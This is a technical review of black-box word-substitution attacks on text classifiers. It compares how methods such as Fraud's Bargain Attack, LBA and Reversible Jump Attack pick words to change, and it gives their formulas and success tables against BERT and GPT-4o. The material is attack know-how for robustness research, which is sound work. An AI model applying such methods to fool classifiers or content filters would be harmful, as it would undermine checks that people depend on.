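In *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) limit every text to 20 replacements and adapt the order in which the attack replaces words. The attack first finds the most damaging substitute for each word in the original text, then tries each of these replacements alone. If none flips the label, it keeps the best one and tries adding each of the others. It repeats this process until the label flips or it reaches the limit.

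In the worked example with five replaceable words, the adaptive search can test 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 sets of positions, compared with 5 for a fixed ranking. It tests each word on its own in the first round, so it would find the change from "funny" to "laughable" then. The search is "monotonic" because it never drops a word it has chosen. In the later example with words a, b and c, it would therefore still start with a and make three changes when two are enough.

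This search is fully specified, and Yang and colleagues tested it almost on its own. They gave it the same source of synonyms as PWWS, WordNet, and the same 20-word ceiling. The adaptive version succeeded more often and changed fewer words in all seven combinations of dataset and classifier, including these three:

| Texts and classifier | PWWS | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | 90.6%, 5.9 words | 95.6%, 4.5 words |
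| AG News, LSTM | 76.8%, 7.7 words | 81.1%, 6.0 words |
| Yahoo questions, two-way LSTM | 67.3%, 3.2 words | 67.9%, 3.0 words |

On IMDB with the convolutional network, removing the ceiling from PWWS raised its success rate to 94.6%, but also raised the average number of words changed to 8.6. The adaptive search, with the ceiling in place, had a slightly higher success rate with about half as many changes. Against a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB, however, PWWS without a ceiling had the higher success rate, at 99.8% compared with 98.9% for the adaptive search.

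When Yang and colleagues enlarged the list of substitutes with words from HowNet, the average number of changes on IMDB with the convolutional network fell further, from 4.5 to 2.1, and every attack succeeded.

### Choosing the search method by text length

Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, use text length to decide how an attack looks for important words. Their method splits the text into N parts instead of deleting every word separately. It deletes each part in turn, then repeats the process on the part whose deletion most lowers the correct label's score, until one word remains.

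Dynamic Select chooses N based on the length of the text. It divides the range of lengths in a validation set into five bins and finds the N that needs the fewest queries in each bin. For IMDB, this gave N = 3 for reviews of up to 600 words, N = 2 for 600 to 800 words, and N = 6 for longer reviews. For AG News, it gave N = 2 in every bin, which is the same as using a fixed N.

Hybrid Select uses a fixed N but switches to testing words one at a time once a part is shorter than 10% of the text. In a 200-word review with N = 3, three rounds of splitting leave a part of about seven words. Finding the first word to attack then takes about 16 queries instead of 200.

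Belde and colleagues tested both methods separately. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDB, Dynamic Select averaged 456 queries per successful attack, compared with 461 for a fixed N of 3 and 425 for the ordinary deletion ranking. Hybrid Select needed 392, and a version that first splits the text into sentences needed 362. All succeeded on 98% or 99% of texts, but the two hybrid versions changed 8% and 9% of the words, while the deletion ranking changed 7%.

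Those tests let the attack change any number of words. In a further experiment on the same classifier and reviews, the deletion ranking succeeded on 18% of texts with a limit of three changed words, 27% with five, 56% with fifteen and 99% with no limit. With a limit of three, the search that splits the text into three parts took 35 queries per success and the deletion ranking took 215, although the deletion ranking succeeded more often. With no limit, the deletion ranking took fewer queries per success than the splitting search.

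## What happens when the attacked positions are drawn at random?

A ranked attack works through the words in one fixed order. An attack that draws positions at random can try any combination of words, including the one-word change to "funny" that the greedy attack missed in the worked example, but many of the words it draws hardly affect the classifier.

Yoo and colleagues changed the ranked greedy attack to visit words in random order and kept everything else the same, including the substitutes and the rule of choosing the most damaging one at each position. The table gives success rates against BERT and average queries per successful attack.

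| Texts and substitutes | Deletion ranking | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp, WordNet | 54.3%, 238 queries | 53.9%, 118 queries |
| Yelp, word embeddings | 33.7%, 189 queries | 29.9%, 61 queries |
| Yelp, HowNet | 91.9%, 364 queries | 72.3%, 279 queries |
| MR, WordNet | 54.0%, 40 queries | 53.4%, 24 queries |
| MR, HowNet | 53.6%, 59 queries | 48.8%, 49 queries |

Random order needs no deletion queries, so it used fewer queries in every row. Its success rate was almost the same with WordNet and much lower on Yelp with HowNet. These attacks had no word limit, so in the additive model the order would not affect success, because either attack could go on to change every word. In practice, order can matter because changes interact. The altered text also had to stay above a similarity threshold, and early changes to unimportant words can bring it close to that threshold before the attack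 reaches the important ones.

The effect on the number of changed words is clearer. In the BERT-Attack test described earlier, attacking words in random order changed more of the text than starting with the most salient words.

### Metropolis-Hastings sampling

Shuffling the words ignores everything the attack could learn about them. Metropolis-Hastings sampling is a more selective kind of random search. It needs a target distribution π, which gives better texts a higher weight, and a proposal distribution q(x′ | x), which is the probability of proposing text x′ when the current text is x. In each round, the search draws a proposal and accepts it with probability

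α = min { 1, [π(x′) × q(x | x′)] / [π(x) × q(x′ | x)] }

If it rejects the proposal, it stays at x for another round. The π terms favour better texts, and the q terms correct for proposals that are more common in one direction than the other.

Suppose there are only two texts, A and B, and B has three times the weight of A. The search should then spend 25% of its rounds at A and 75% at B. From A it proposes B 80% of the time, and from B it proposes A 40% of the time. Otherwise it proposes no change.

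| Move | Ratio in the formula | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | (3 × 0.4) / (1 × 0.8) = 1.5 | 1 |
| B to A | (1 × 0.8) / (3 × 0.4) = 0.67 | 0.67 |

In 1,000 rounds, with 250 at A and 750 at B, the search moves from A to B 250 × 0.8 × 1 = 200 times and from B to A 750 × 0.4 × 0.67 ≈ 200 times. These moves cancel out, so the proportions stay at 25% and 75%. Without the q terms, the search would accept a move from B to A only a third of the time and would spend 14% of its rounds at A.

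The formula uses only ratios of weights, so an attack never has to add up the weights of all possible texts. The attack also sometimes accepts a worse text, which lets it pass through a bad combination of words on the way to a good one. The method samples texts in proportion to their weight rather than looking for the best one, so an attack has to record the texts it visits and choose among them.

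Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, had already used this method against text classifiers. Their target multiplies the sentence's probability under a language model by the classifier's score for a wrong label. The attack inserts, replaces or deletes words, but visits the positions repeatedly in order from first to last, so only the changes are random. Without access to the classifier's gradients, the attack accepted 17.9% of its proposals on IMDB reviews and 9.7% on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

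That target does not require the altered text to keep its meaning. In one sentence, the attack changed "a device near his mouth" to "a device near his car", which can change the correct answer as well as the predicted one. Yoo and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because they could not replicate its results.

### How Fraud's Bargain Attack draws a change

Fraud's Bargain Attack (FBA), the soft-label attack by Ni and colleagues, also makes the positions random. They say that no earlier work combined substitution, insertion and removal, although the attack by Zhang and colleagues did so. FBA gets its proposals from what they call the word manipulation process:

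1. It draws an action: substitute a word (60% of the time), insert one (20%) or remove one (20%).
2. It draws a position, with higher probabilities for more salient words.
3. It draws a new word if the action needs one. Half of the substitutes come from the k nearest words in BERT's embedding space. The rest come from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from its context, and most of these are among its k likeliest words. For an insertion, the attack places a word from the language model to the left of the chosen position.
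4. It accepts or rejects the altered text with the Metropolis-Hastings formula.

After a set number of rounds, FBA returns the visited text with the fewest changes among those that flipped the label.

Unusually, the attack removes a word with a probability of only 1/k after drawing "remove" and a position, and otherwise leaves the text unchanged. Ni and colleagues chose this value to make a particular removal about as likely as a particular insertion. If k were 50, only 0.4% of proposals would remove a word.

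### Position probabilities for a short review

FBA measures each word's saliency I_i by deletion, using the correct label's raw score. It then turns these values into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(position i) = exp(I_i) / [exp(I_1) + exp(I_2) + … + exp(I_W)]

The table below uses the review "A funny and touching film, beautifully acted" from the first section. The drops it lists match the invented probabilities given there if deleting a word lowers only the raw positive score. The table also assumes that deleting "a" or "and" has no effect.

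| Word | Fall in raw score | Probability of drawing it | Place in a strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautifully | 1.69 | 33% | 1 |
| touching | 1.32 | 23% | 2 |
| funny | 0.93 | 15% | 3 |
| acted | 0.39 | 9% | 4 |
| film | 0.14 | 7% | 5 |
| a | 0 | 6% | excluded |
| and | 0 | 6% | excluded |

A strict ranking always changes "beautifully" and "touching" before it tries "funny". FBA draws "funny" first about one time in six, so it can find the one-word change to "laughable" without changing the other two words first. If the probabilities stayed the same, ten draws would include "funny" at least once 81% of the time, though the attack would still have to draw the right substitute.

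The softmax is much less selective in longer texts. Suppose one word in a 215-word review has a fall of 2.0 and the other 214 have none. Its weight is exp(2.0) = 7.4 and each of the others has a weight of 1, so FBA draws the important word only 3.3% of the time, whereas a strict ranking would start with it.

Drawing positions at random also doesn't remove the need for deletion queries. The acceptance formula includes the probability of proposing the reverse change, so the attack must compute saliencies for every proposed text, even one it then rejects. For a 215-word review, that takes about 216 queries per round. Ni and colleagues report running times instead of query counts. FBA took 159 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 3.7 seconds for PWWS.

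### What the target distribution rewards

FBA's target adds a measure of attack success to the semantic similarity score:

π(x′) is proportional to R + λ × sim(x, x′)

For a classifier with K labels that gives the correct label y a score of F_y(x′), R is 1 − F_y(x′) while this score is above 1/K, and stays at 1 − 1/K below that. This cap is meant to stop rewarding further drops in the score once the attack has succeeded, so that only similarity can raise the weight.

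With two labels, the cut-off comes exactly at the flip, but with more labels it can come later. If a news classifier with four topics gives the correct topic 0.40 and another topic 0.45, the label has already flipped, but R is 0.60 and can still rise to 0.75. The target therefore keeps rewarding unnecessary changes until the correct topic's score falls to 0.25.

The weight has no separate term for the number of perturbed words. Two texts that flip the classifier's prediction and are past the cut-off have equal weights if their similarity scores are equal, even if one changes three words and the other eight. Only the similarity term and the final choice of the least-changed text keep the number low. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, from the same group, instead samples the number of perturbed words.

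The similarity term is also weak. With λ = 1 and four labels, a flipped text past the cut-off with a similarity of 0.95 has a weight of 0.75 + 0.95 = 1.70. If forward and reverse proposals are equally likely, the attack accepts a move from this text to one with a similarity of 0.90 with probability 1.65 / 1.70, or 97%. Even a flipped text with a similarity of 0.2 would have more than half the weight of the first text.

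Texts unrelated to the original vastly outnumber those close to it, so a very long run would spend almost all its time on unrelated texts. FBA probably finds close texts because it starts at the original and stops after a limited number of rounds.

Ni and colleagues argue that the process can correct a bad change by reversing it. It rarely would. If k is 50, a changed position has a 10% chance of selection, and the original word is on both lists of candidates, the chance of proposing to restore that word is about

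0.6 × 0.1 × (0.5/50 + 0.4/50) = 0.1%

per round. The chance is higher if the language model strongly expects the original word. Attacks such as HQA-Attack test restorations deliberately.

### The theorem called aperiodicity

Ni and colleagues support their method with a theorem that the word manipulation process is aperiodic. Their proof shows that the process could turn any text into any other by inserting all the words of the new text, then removing all the words of the old one. Every step has a probability above zero, so the whole sequence does too.

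This argument shows that the process is irreducible, meaning it can get from any state to any other. An irreducible process is also aperiodic if the numbers of steps in which it can return to a state have no common divisor greater than 1. A process that always switches between texts A and B is irreducible but not aperiodic, because it can return to A only after an even number of steps.

The theorem is still true, for a simpler reason. A "remove" draw usually leaves the text unchanged, so the process can return to the same text in one step and therefore has period 1. The reachability argument also needs a small correction. It adds the new words after the old ones, but the process only inserts to the left of an existing word, so the new words must go before the first old word. Ni's doctoral thesis, *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024), repeats the theorem and the proof.

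The paper also uses the theorem to guarantee that the reverse proposal in the acceptance formula has a probability above zero. Being able to reach a text eventually does not guarantee this, because the formula requires that a single step can reverse the change. Most changes can be reversed in one step, since the language model gives every word in its vocabulary some probability, but the removal of the last word cannot be, because the process cannot insert a word at the end.

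Metropolis-Hastings sampling relies on irreducibility and aperiodicity to converge to its target distribution in the long run, but these properties guarantee nothing about a run of limited length. Even convergence would not help here, because π gives so much weight to unrelated texts. If texts could grow without limit, the weights would not have a finite sum, so π would not be a probability distribution.

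### Results of Fraud's Bargain Attack

The table gives success rates and modification rates against BERT-type classifiers. The last column shows results for the word manipulation process alone, which keeps every proposal without deciding whether to accept or reject it.

| Texts | FBA | PWWS | Process without acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 81.9%, 11.0% | 76.8%, 17.9% | 21.4%, 17.2% |
| SST-2 | 99.3%, 10.1% | 93.9%, 17.2% | 52.4%, 18.1% |
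| IMDB | 100%, 5.9% | 94.1%, 6.2% | 79.1%, 8.0% |

On AG News, FBA changed about five words in an item of average length, and PWWS changed about eight. Ni reports that the classifier was a distilled version of RoBERTa and concludes from the gap between the first and last columns that the acceptance step is effective.

Part of that gap probably comes from the definition of success. Ni and colleagues count as successes only texts with a modification rate below 25% and a similarity above 0.5, so their evaluation sets a maximum number of changes, although the attack does not. For a 43-word news item, the maximum is ten words, which a process that never rejects a change can soon exceed. On IMDB reviews, where the maximum is about 53 words, the process without acceptance did much better.

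At least one of its results looks like a copying error. On AG News, its average similarity and its word overlap with the original each match to four decimal places across two very different classifiers, although its success and modification rates differ.

FBA's lead over PWWS does not show that choosing positions at random works better than ranking them. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet. Ni and colleagues also used FBA with WordNet to attack a smaller network, which they call TextCNN, on AG News.

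| Attack on TextCNN | Success rate | Modification rate |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 85.3% | 16.5% |
| FBA with WordNet | 55.1% | 15.1% |
| FBA, substitutions only | 87.0% | 14.3% |
| FBA, usual settings | 93.1% | 10.3% |

When FBA took its words from WordNet, it succeeded far less often than PWWS. Without insertions and removals, it lost most of its lead. FBA's better results therefore depend heavily on the language model's candidate words and on inserting and removing words, which complicates any comparison with greedy attacks. No test replaces only FBA's random positions with ranked ones.

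### Random acceptance with regular restoration

Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, come closer to isolating the effect of random acceptance. Their soft-label attack picks three consecutive words at random, with no preference for salient ones, and asks a language model to propose two to four words in their place. It accepts the new text with probability

min { 1, exp[C(x′) − C(x)] }

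where C is a score that falls if the text becomes less fluent than the original, if its similarity drops below 0.95, or if the correct label is still ahead. The last penalty disappears exactly when the label flips, however many labels there are. The rule leaves out the proposal probabilities, so it only resembles Metropolis-Hastings sampling.

The exponential makes R&R much stricter than FBA. With the published weights, a fall in similarity from 0.95 to 0.90 lowers C by 1 if nothing else changes, so R&R accepts the move 37% of the time. In the FBA example, the same fall was accepted with 97% probability.

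Every ten rounds, R&R takes each text whose label has flipped and undoes any edits that aren't needed to keep it flipped. This restoration step had a large effect in tests on news topics and fake news. The attack did worst without it, better with one pass at the end, and best with regular passes. Random acceptance also beat a greedy version that accepted only improvements. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the greedy version getting stuck at local maxima.

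Under a strict similarity requirement of 0.95, the full attack succeeded on 54.1% of AG News items against BERT, compared with 28.8% for CLARE and 16.8% for TextFooler. But it took 15.8 seconds per film review on the MR dataset, while TextFooler took 0.45 seconds.

### Learning positions from flipped labels

FBA and R&R need the classifier's scores. TextHacker, the hard-label attack by Yu and colleagues, instead uses texts whose labels have already flipped to learn which positions matter. When it revises a changed word and the label stays flipped, it lowers that position's importance by a fixed amount. If the original label returns, it raises the importance by the same amount.

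TextHacker then draws positions to revise with probability proportional to 1 − σ(importance), where σ is the logistic function. A position with an importance of −2 is therefore about seven times as likely to be drawn as one with an importance of 2. FBA favours important words to flip the label, whereas TextHacker favours unimportant ones to undo changes while keeping the label flipped.

LBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, uses label flips in its acceptance rule instead. After the usual random start, it puts some of the original words back and records which positions still differ. From then on, each round works as follows:

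1. Draw one of the recorded positions, all with equal probability, and a random synonym for the word there.
2. Calculate an acceptance probability without querying the classifier.
3. If the attack accepts the text, submit it to the classifier. If the label is flipped, restore any original words that it can without losing the flip, and update the record of which positions matter.

LBA can reject unpromising proposed texts without using any queries, while FBA needs a full set of deletion queries for every proposal.

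LBA's target multiplies two parts:

π(x′) = [exp(f_j) / Σ exp(f_t)] × Q(x′)

Here f_j is the number of recorded label flips that involved position j, which the proposal changes, and the sum runs over all positions t in the text. Q is a weighted sum of four quality measures. The reduction in the modification rate since the random start has a weight of 0.50, similarity has 0.25, and grammar and fluency share the remaining 0.25. Unlike FBA's target, this one directly rewards changing fewer words.

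The formula for fluency seems to have the wrong sign. Its value rises with perplexity, which is higher for texts that a language model predicts less well, so as printed it would give less fluent texts higher scores.

Using raw counts inside an exponential could also give early luck too much influence. A position with five more flips than another gets about 148 times the weight, since exp(5) ≈ 148.

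Guo and colleagues describe LBA as inspired by Metropolis-Hastings sampling, but it departs from that method in two ways. The q terms in its formula come from similarity scores, although the attack draws positions and synonyms uniformly at random. The target distribution also changes whenever the flip counts do, so the usual guarantee of convergence to a fixed distribution does not apply.

Drawing only from the recorded positions makes the search manageable, but it can exclude the smallest change that would flip the label. In the HQA-Attack tests on IMDB reviews, the random start changed 31% of the words. If every word were equally likely to be included, both words in a particular pair would be available only about 10% of the time. The chance is probably higher for an influential pair, because the random start ends only when the label flips. Putting words back before recording the positions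 leaves fewer positions to draw from.

### LBA at low query budgets

In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the hard-label attacks again used the same random start, so they had the same success rate. The table gives their modification rates against BERT.

| Texts | Queries | Shared success rate | LBA | TextHoaxer | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 25.2% |
| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 15.8% | 14.4% |
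| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 33.7% |
| AG News | 300 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 17.7% | 14.9% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% | 23.7% |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6% | 11.3% | 12.9% |

With 200 queries, LBA changed about 12 words in a Yelp review of average length, TextHoaxer about 26 and HQA-Attack about 36. More queries helped the other attacks much more than they helped LBA. On AG News, HQA-Attack changed a larger share of the words than LBA, but tripling the query budget reduced the difference from 19 percentage points to 2. The sampling method is therefore most useful when queries are scarce.

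TextFooler, which uses the classifier's scores, succeeded on only 16.1% of AG News items with 100 queries per item. Ranking the words in a 43-word item takes almost half of those queries.

LBA also kept its advantage when the classifiers were large language models, but it changed many words. Against a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50.7% of Yelp reviews with 200 queries and changed 22.3% of the words, or about 34 per review. The other attacks changed between 31% and 35%.

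A test on MR reviews gives more direct evidence that the flip counts help. With them, 28.8% of the texts that LBA accepted had a flipped label, compared with 21.8% without them. The modification rates, 14.0% for the full attack and 16.6% without the counts, are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues say the test used 100 queries, but the figures for the full attack match their main results for 50 queries, and their main result for 100 queries is a modification rate of 12.4%. If the version without the counts did use 100 queries, the counts may help more than the test suggests.

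An average doesn't show whether a few texts had very many changes, so Guo and colleagues also plotted the distribution of modification rates at the smallest budgets. The curves show the share of adversarial texts at or below each rate. LBA's curve was above those of the other hard-label attacks on all four datasets. Since the attacks had equal success rates, LBA would also have had the most successes if a limit on the modification rate had been applied afterwards. The curves compare whole sets of texts, so another attack may still have found a smaller change for some of them.

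## Can the number of changed words itself be sampled?

The random searches in the previous section sample positions or edits, and the number of changed words depends on which samples they accept. Reversible Jump Attack (RJA), a soft-label attack by Ni and colleagues, samples the number first. In each round, it proposes a number of changed words that is one higher or one lower than in the current text. It is named after a sampling method for problems in which the number of unknowns is itself unknown.

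### Reversible-jump sampling

Green (1995), in *Reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo computation and Bayesian model determination*, demonstrated the method on the dates of coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. He assumed that the rate of disasters was constant except for occasional jumps to a new level. With k jumps, there are k dates and k + 1 levels to estimate, or 2k + 1 unknowns. Since k is also unknown, the sampler has to move between sets of three, five, seven or more numbers.

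Green's sampler has four kinds of move. One adjusts a level and another adjusts a date, and both leave k unchanged. A "birth" adds a jump at a random date, and a "death" removes a random jump. The share of rounds spent at each value of k estimates its probability.

Every move must be reversible, which takes some care when the number of unknowns changes. Suppose a death merges two levels, θ₁ and θ₂, into their average θ. The distance between them can't be recovered from the average, so the reverse move draws a random number u and sets θ₁ = θ + u and θ₂ = θ − u. Each side of the move then involves two numbers. The acceptance formula also gains a factor for how much the transformation stretches the space, which is 2 here.

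Fan, Sisson and Davies (2010), in *Reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo and multi-model samplers*, describe the method as an extension of Metropolis-Hastings sampling to more general spaces. Hastie and Green (2011), in *Model Choice using Reversible Jump Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, call it "just Metropolis–Hastings", set up so that the number of unknowns can vary and the choice of move can depend on the current state. The acceptance formula must then include the probability of choosing each move. They add that discrete unknowns cause no extra difficulty.

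Words are discrete, so RJA needs no stretching factor. It doesn't need a varying number of unknowns either, because a text of W words can be a list of W entries, each holding either the original word or a substitute, and changing another word only alters one entry. Similarly, Hastie and Green note that in models where removing a component is the same as setting it to zero, the ordinary formula leads to exactly the same algorithm as the reversible jump formula.

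Ni and colleagues expect their reversible jump attack (RJA) to outperform one based on Metropolis-Hastings sampling because reversible jumps handle changes of dimension better. For word substitutions, the two sampling methods are the same, so any advantage must come from RJA's proposals, target distribution or substitute words.

### One round of the attack

Like Fraud's Bargain Attack, RJA measures saliency by deletion, using raw scores, but it does so only once, on the original text. Each round then has four steps:

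1. Propose one more changed word or one fewer.
2. Choose a word. For an increase, all unchanged words are equally likely. For a decrease, all changed words are.
3. For an increase, draw a substitute at random from the words that are both among a language model's 30 likeliest predictions and in a list of synonyms from HowNet. For a decrease, put the original word back.
4. Accept or reject the new text with the Metropolis-Hastings formula.

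In the main tests, RJA runs for 1,000 rounds and then returns the label-flipping text most similar to the original, even if it has visited another with fewer changes. Each round needs only one query because the saliencies are fixed. A 280-word review takes about 1,281 queries in total, which Fraud's Bargain Attack would use in five rounds.

### Proposing one word more or one fewer

Let A be the total saliency of the changed words and B the total saliency of the unchanged ones. Then

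P(one fewer) = exp(A) / [exp(A) + exp(B)]

and otherwise the attack proposes one more. Suppose a six-word text has saliencies of 0.2, 1.5, 2.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 4.6.

| Saliencies of the changed words | A | B | Chance of proposing one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | 0 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 2.1 and 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| 2.1 and 1.5 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
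| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 0.07 |

The proposals favour growth until the changed words hold half the total saliency, and then favour restoration. Two changes are enough to reverse the preference if they fall on the most salient words, while four changes to the least salient words leave it almost as strong as at the start. (In the first row there is nothing to restore, and the paper gives no rule for that case.)

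This makes the proposed number depend on the text, but not on the classifier's margin. If changing the 2.1 word flips the label, the next proposal is still more likely to add a change than to remove one. If flipping the label takes five changes, the proposals become more likely to restore a word than to change another long before the attack reaches five.

Saliency also has no influence on which word the attack picks. In step 2, the word with a saliency of 2.1 is no more likely to be chosen than the one with 0.1, although Ni and colleagues say that giving more importance to salient words helps the attack propose good texts. On average, the attack would have to pick about half the words in a text to reach half of its total saliency.

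Equal probabilities may also explain why RJA often changes minor parts of speech, such as pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions. These made up 30% of the words it changed on AG News, compared with 16% for PWWS, the weighted-saliency attack. Ni and colleagues suggest that classifiers may be vulnerable to changes in such words, but an attack that ignores saliency when choosing positions would change many of them anyway, because they are common.

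### How the acceptance rule responds

The acceptance formula compares the chance of proposing a change with the chance of proposing its reversal. Suppose the attack has already changed the 2.1 word and now proposes also changing the 1.5 word, which has five possible substitutes.

| Direction | Choice of number | Choice of word | Choice of substitute | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the 1.5 word | 0.60 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.024 |
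| Restore it | 0.93 | 1/2 | none needed | 0.47 |

The reversal is about 19 times as likely to be proposed as the original change, so the attack accepts the change unless it makes the text's weight under the target distribution at least 19 times smaller. The attack proposes restorations often, but if the two texts have equal weights, it accepts only 5% of them. As in the earlier example with texts A and B, this correction keeps lopsided proposals from affecting where the search spends its time in the long run.

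In long texts, the totals inside the exponentials can become so large that the search stalls. Suppose each word of a 280-word review has a saliency of 0.1, for a total of 28. With ten words changed, the chance that the attack proposes restoring a word is about 5 in a trillion, and it reaches 5% only when about 125 words have changed. If the attack accepted every proposal, it would keep changing words until it had altered almost half the review.

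The acceptance rule prevents this, but it also blocks useful changes. The attack would almost never propose undoing its first change, so the rule would almost never accept a first change. With five substitutes per word, even a first change that made the text's weight 100 times larger would have about a one in eight million chance of being accepted. The search would probably spend all 1,000 rounds at the original text.

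The paper's own example has this problem if its saliencies are raw scores, as the method requires. In "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers", they add up to 50.1. RJA's successful change, from "because" to "as", would have an acceptance probability below one in 10^16, even for a classifier 99.9% confident in the original label. The saliencies may instead be percentages, which would add up to 0.5. The search would then move freely, but the count proposal would be close to a coin toss, with a 35% to 65% chance of proposing one word fewer whichever words had changed.

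RJA flipped the labels of most long reviews in the published tests, so it must have avoided the problem. Deleting a word from a long review often has little effect or even raises the score, which would keep the total low. The software may also calculate the probabilities differently from the paper.

### No penalty for extra words

RJA's target distribution multiplies the classifier's doubt about the correct label y by the semantic similarity score:

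π(x′) is proportional to (1 − F_y(x′)) × sim(x, x′)

Fraud's Bargain Attack adds the classifier's score and the similarity, which is less strict than multiplying them. If two texts have the same classifier score, multiplying gives a text with a similarity of 0.2 about a fifth of the weight of one with 0.95. With adding, it had more than half the weight in the previous section's four-label example.

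However, the first factor keeps rising after the label has flipped. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the correct label 0.49 and the text has a similarity of 0.95, for a weight of 0.48. If further changes lower these values to 0.05 and 0.85, the weight rises to 0.81, even though the shorter list of changes had already flipped the label.

The target, like that of Fraud's Bargain Attack, has no term for the number of changed words, and texts with many changes far outnumber those with few. The table gives the share of the total weight for texts with each number of changes, assuming that each word in the six-word text has five substitutes, each change lowers the similarity by 0.1, and the classifier's score stays the same.

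| Changed words | Possible texts | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 31 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 375 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 2,500 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 9,375 | 24% |
| 5 | 18,750 | 40% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 27% |

If a sampler converged to this distribution, 91% of the texts it sampled would have at least four changed words. Changing words also usually lowers the correct label's score, which would raise that share further.

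Green's coal-mining model gives each possible number of unknowns, k, a prior probability from a Poisson distribution with a maximum. An attack could similarly divide a text's weight by a constant for each changed word. With a constant of 30, texts with at least four changes would hold only about 0.3% of the weight in the example. RJA has no such factor. Its jumps let the number of changed words vary, but nothing in its target distribution favours the smallest number that works.

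### Modification Reduction

Ni and colleagues added a second procedure, Metropolis-Hastings Modification Reduction (MMR), to lower the number of changed words. It runs after each round of RJA, which tends to add changes, and passes its result to the next round.

MMR first decides separately for each changed word whether to keep the substitute. For a word with saliency I,

P(keep the substitute) = exp(I) / [1 + exp(I)]

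The probability is 89% for the 2.1 word, 82% for the 1.5 word and 52% for the 0.1 word. If the 2.1 and 1.5 words have both changed, MMR proposes keeping both substitutes 73% of the time, restoring only the 1.5 word 16% of the time, only the 2.1 word 9%, and both 2%.

MMR can restore several words at once, so it can undo a pair of changes that cancel each other out. Attacks that restore one word at a time can miss such pairs. But MMR still relies on saliency to decide which changes to keep. In the film example, "because" had a saliency of −0.1, so MMR would propose undoing the only necessary change slightly more than half the time.

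The acceptance rule for this step doesn't work as printed. It requires the probability of the reverse proposal, which would have to change a restored word again. The restoration step can only keep or restore substitutes, so that probability is zero and the rule would reject every restoration. A workable version would store the old substitute and choose between it and the original word each time. The rule would then multiply the ratio of the two texts' weights by exp(I) for each restored word, to correct for how rarely MMR proposes restoring salient words.

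Even in that version, the attack could accept a restoration that brings back the original label, because the target doesn't separately require the label to stay flipped. Deterministic restoration rejects such steps. MMR still keeps the earlier success, since it records the texts it visits.

MMR's second step keeps the same positions and draws a new substitute for every changed word. If the candidate lists stay the same, the proposal probabilities cancel, and the chance of acceptance depends only on the two texts' weights. As in TAMPERS, better substitutes can make up for a restored word, but redrawing them all risks losing good ones. Five changed words with five candidates each give 3,125 combinations.

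In the paper's main text, the attack returns the successful text with the highest similarity, but in the pseudocode it returns the one with the fewest changes. The reported modification rates could depend on which rule the software follows.

### Results with and without the reduction step

The tests used AG News, SST-2, IMDB and Emotion, a dataset of short texts with six emotion labels. The table gives success rates and modification rates against BERT-type classifiers.

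| Texts | RJA | RJA with MMR | Particle swarm | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1%, 11.1% | 96.7%, 10.3% | 93.4%, 21.6% | 76.8%, 17.9% |
| Emotion | 97.1%, 8.5% | 97.3%, 7.1% | 94.3%, 12.0% | 91.8%, 10.2% |
| SST-2 | 96.4%, 15.3% | 98.7%, 11.2% | 96.6%, 17.2% | 93.9%, 17.2% |
| IMDB | 92.1%, 5.9% | 100%, 4.3% | 99.1%, 6.3% | 99.0%, 7.8% |

Adding MMR lowered the modification rate on every dataset. The average number of changed words fell from about 3.0 to 2.2 on SST-2, by about a third of a word on AG News and Emotion, and by four or five words on the much longer IMDB reviews. The largest relative reduction in the rate, from 6.6% to 3.3%, was on IMDB against a smaller classifier called TextCNN. The paper describes TextCNN as an embedding layer followed by an LSTM, so it is not a convolutional network despite its name.

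MMR also raised the success rates, which restoring words cannot do by itself. The new substitutes probably helped, as did the extra attempts, since each round can now test three texts instead of one. The paper does not compare the two versions at the same number of queries, or test MMR when it only restores words.

On IMDB, RJA without MMR had the lowest success rate in the table, while TextFooler succeeded on 96.3% of reviews and changed 5.6% of the words. A plausible reason is that RJA chooses words with equal probabilities, and a long review contains many words that hardly affect the classifier's prediction.

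The paper doesn't compare RJA with Fraud's Bargain Attack. Ni says in his thesis that RJA and MMR reduce excessive changes without making the attack less effective. On AG News, RJA with MMR had a success rate about 15 percentage points higher than Fraud's Bargain Attack and changed slightly fewer words. But on SST-2, Fraud's Bargain Attack did slightly better on both measures, even though its success rate excluded texts with too many changes. The PWWS figures for these two datasets are the same in both papers, so the comparison is probably reasonable.

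### Was it the sampled number that helped?

No experiment compares RJA with a version that fixes the number of changes and leaves everything else the same. The paper also gives only average modification rates, which don't show how the number varied between texts or whether it came close to m*(x).

The substitutes clearly matter. Ni and colleagues tried different candidate lists for RJA with MMR against the smaller classifier on AG News.

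| Source of substitutes | Success rate | Modification rate |
|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 85.1% | 13.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, a language model | 90.1% | 11.3% |
| Words in both lists | 93.8% | 9.9% |

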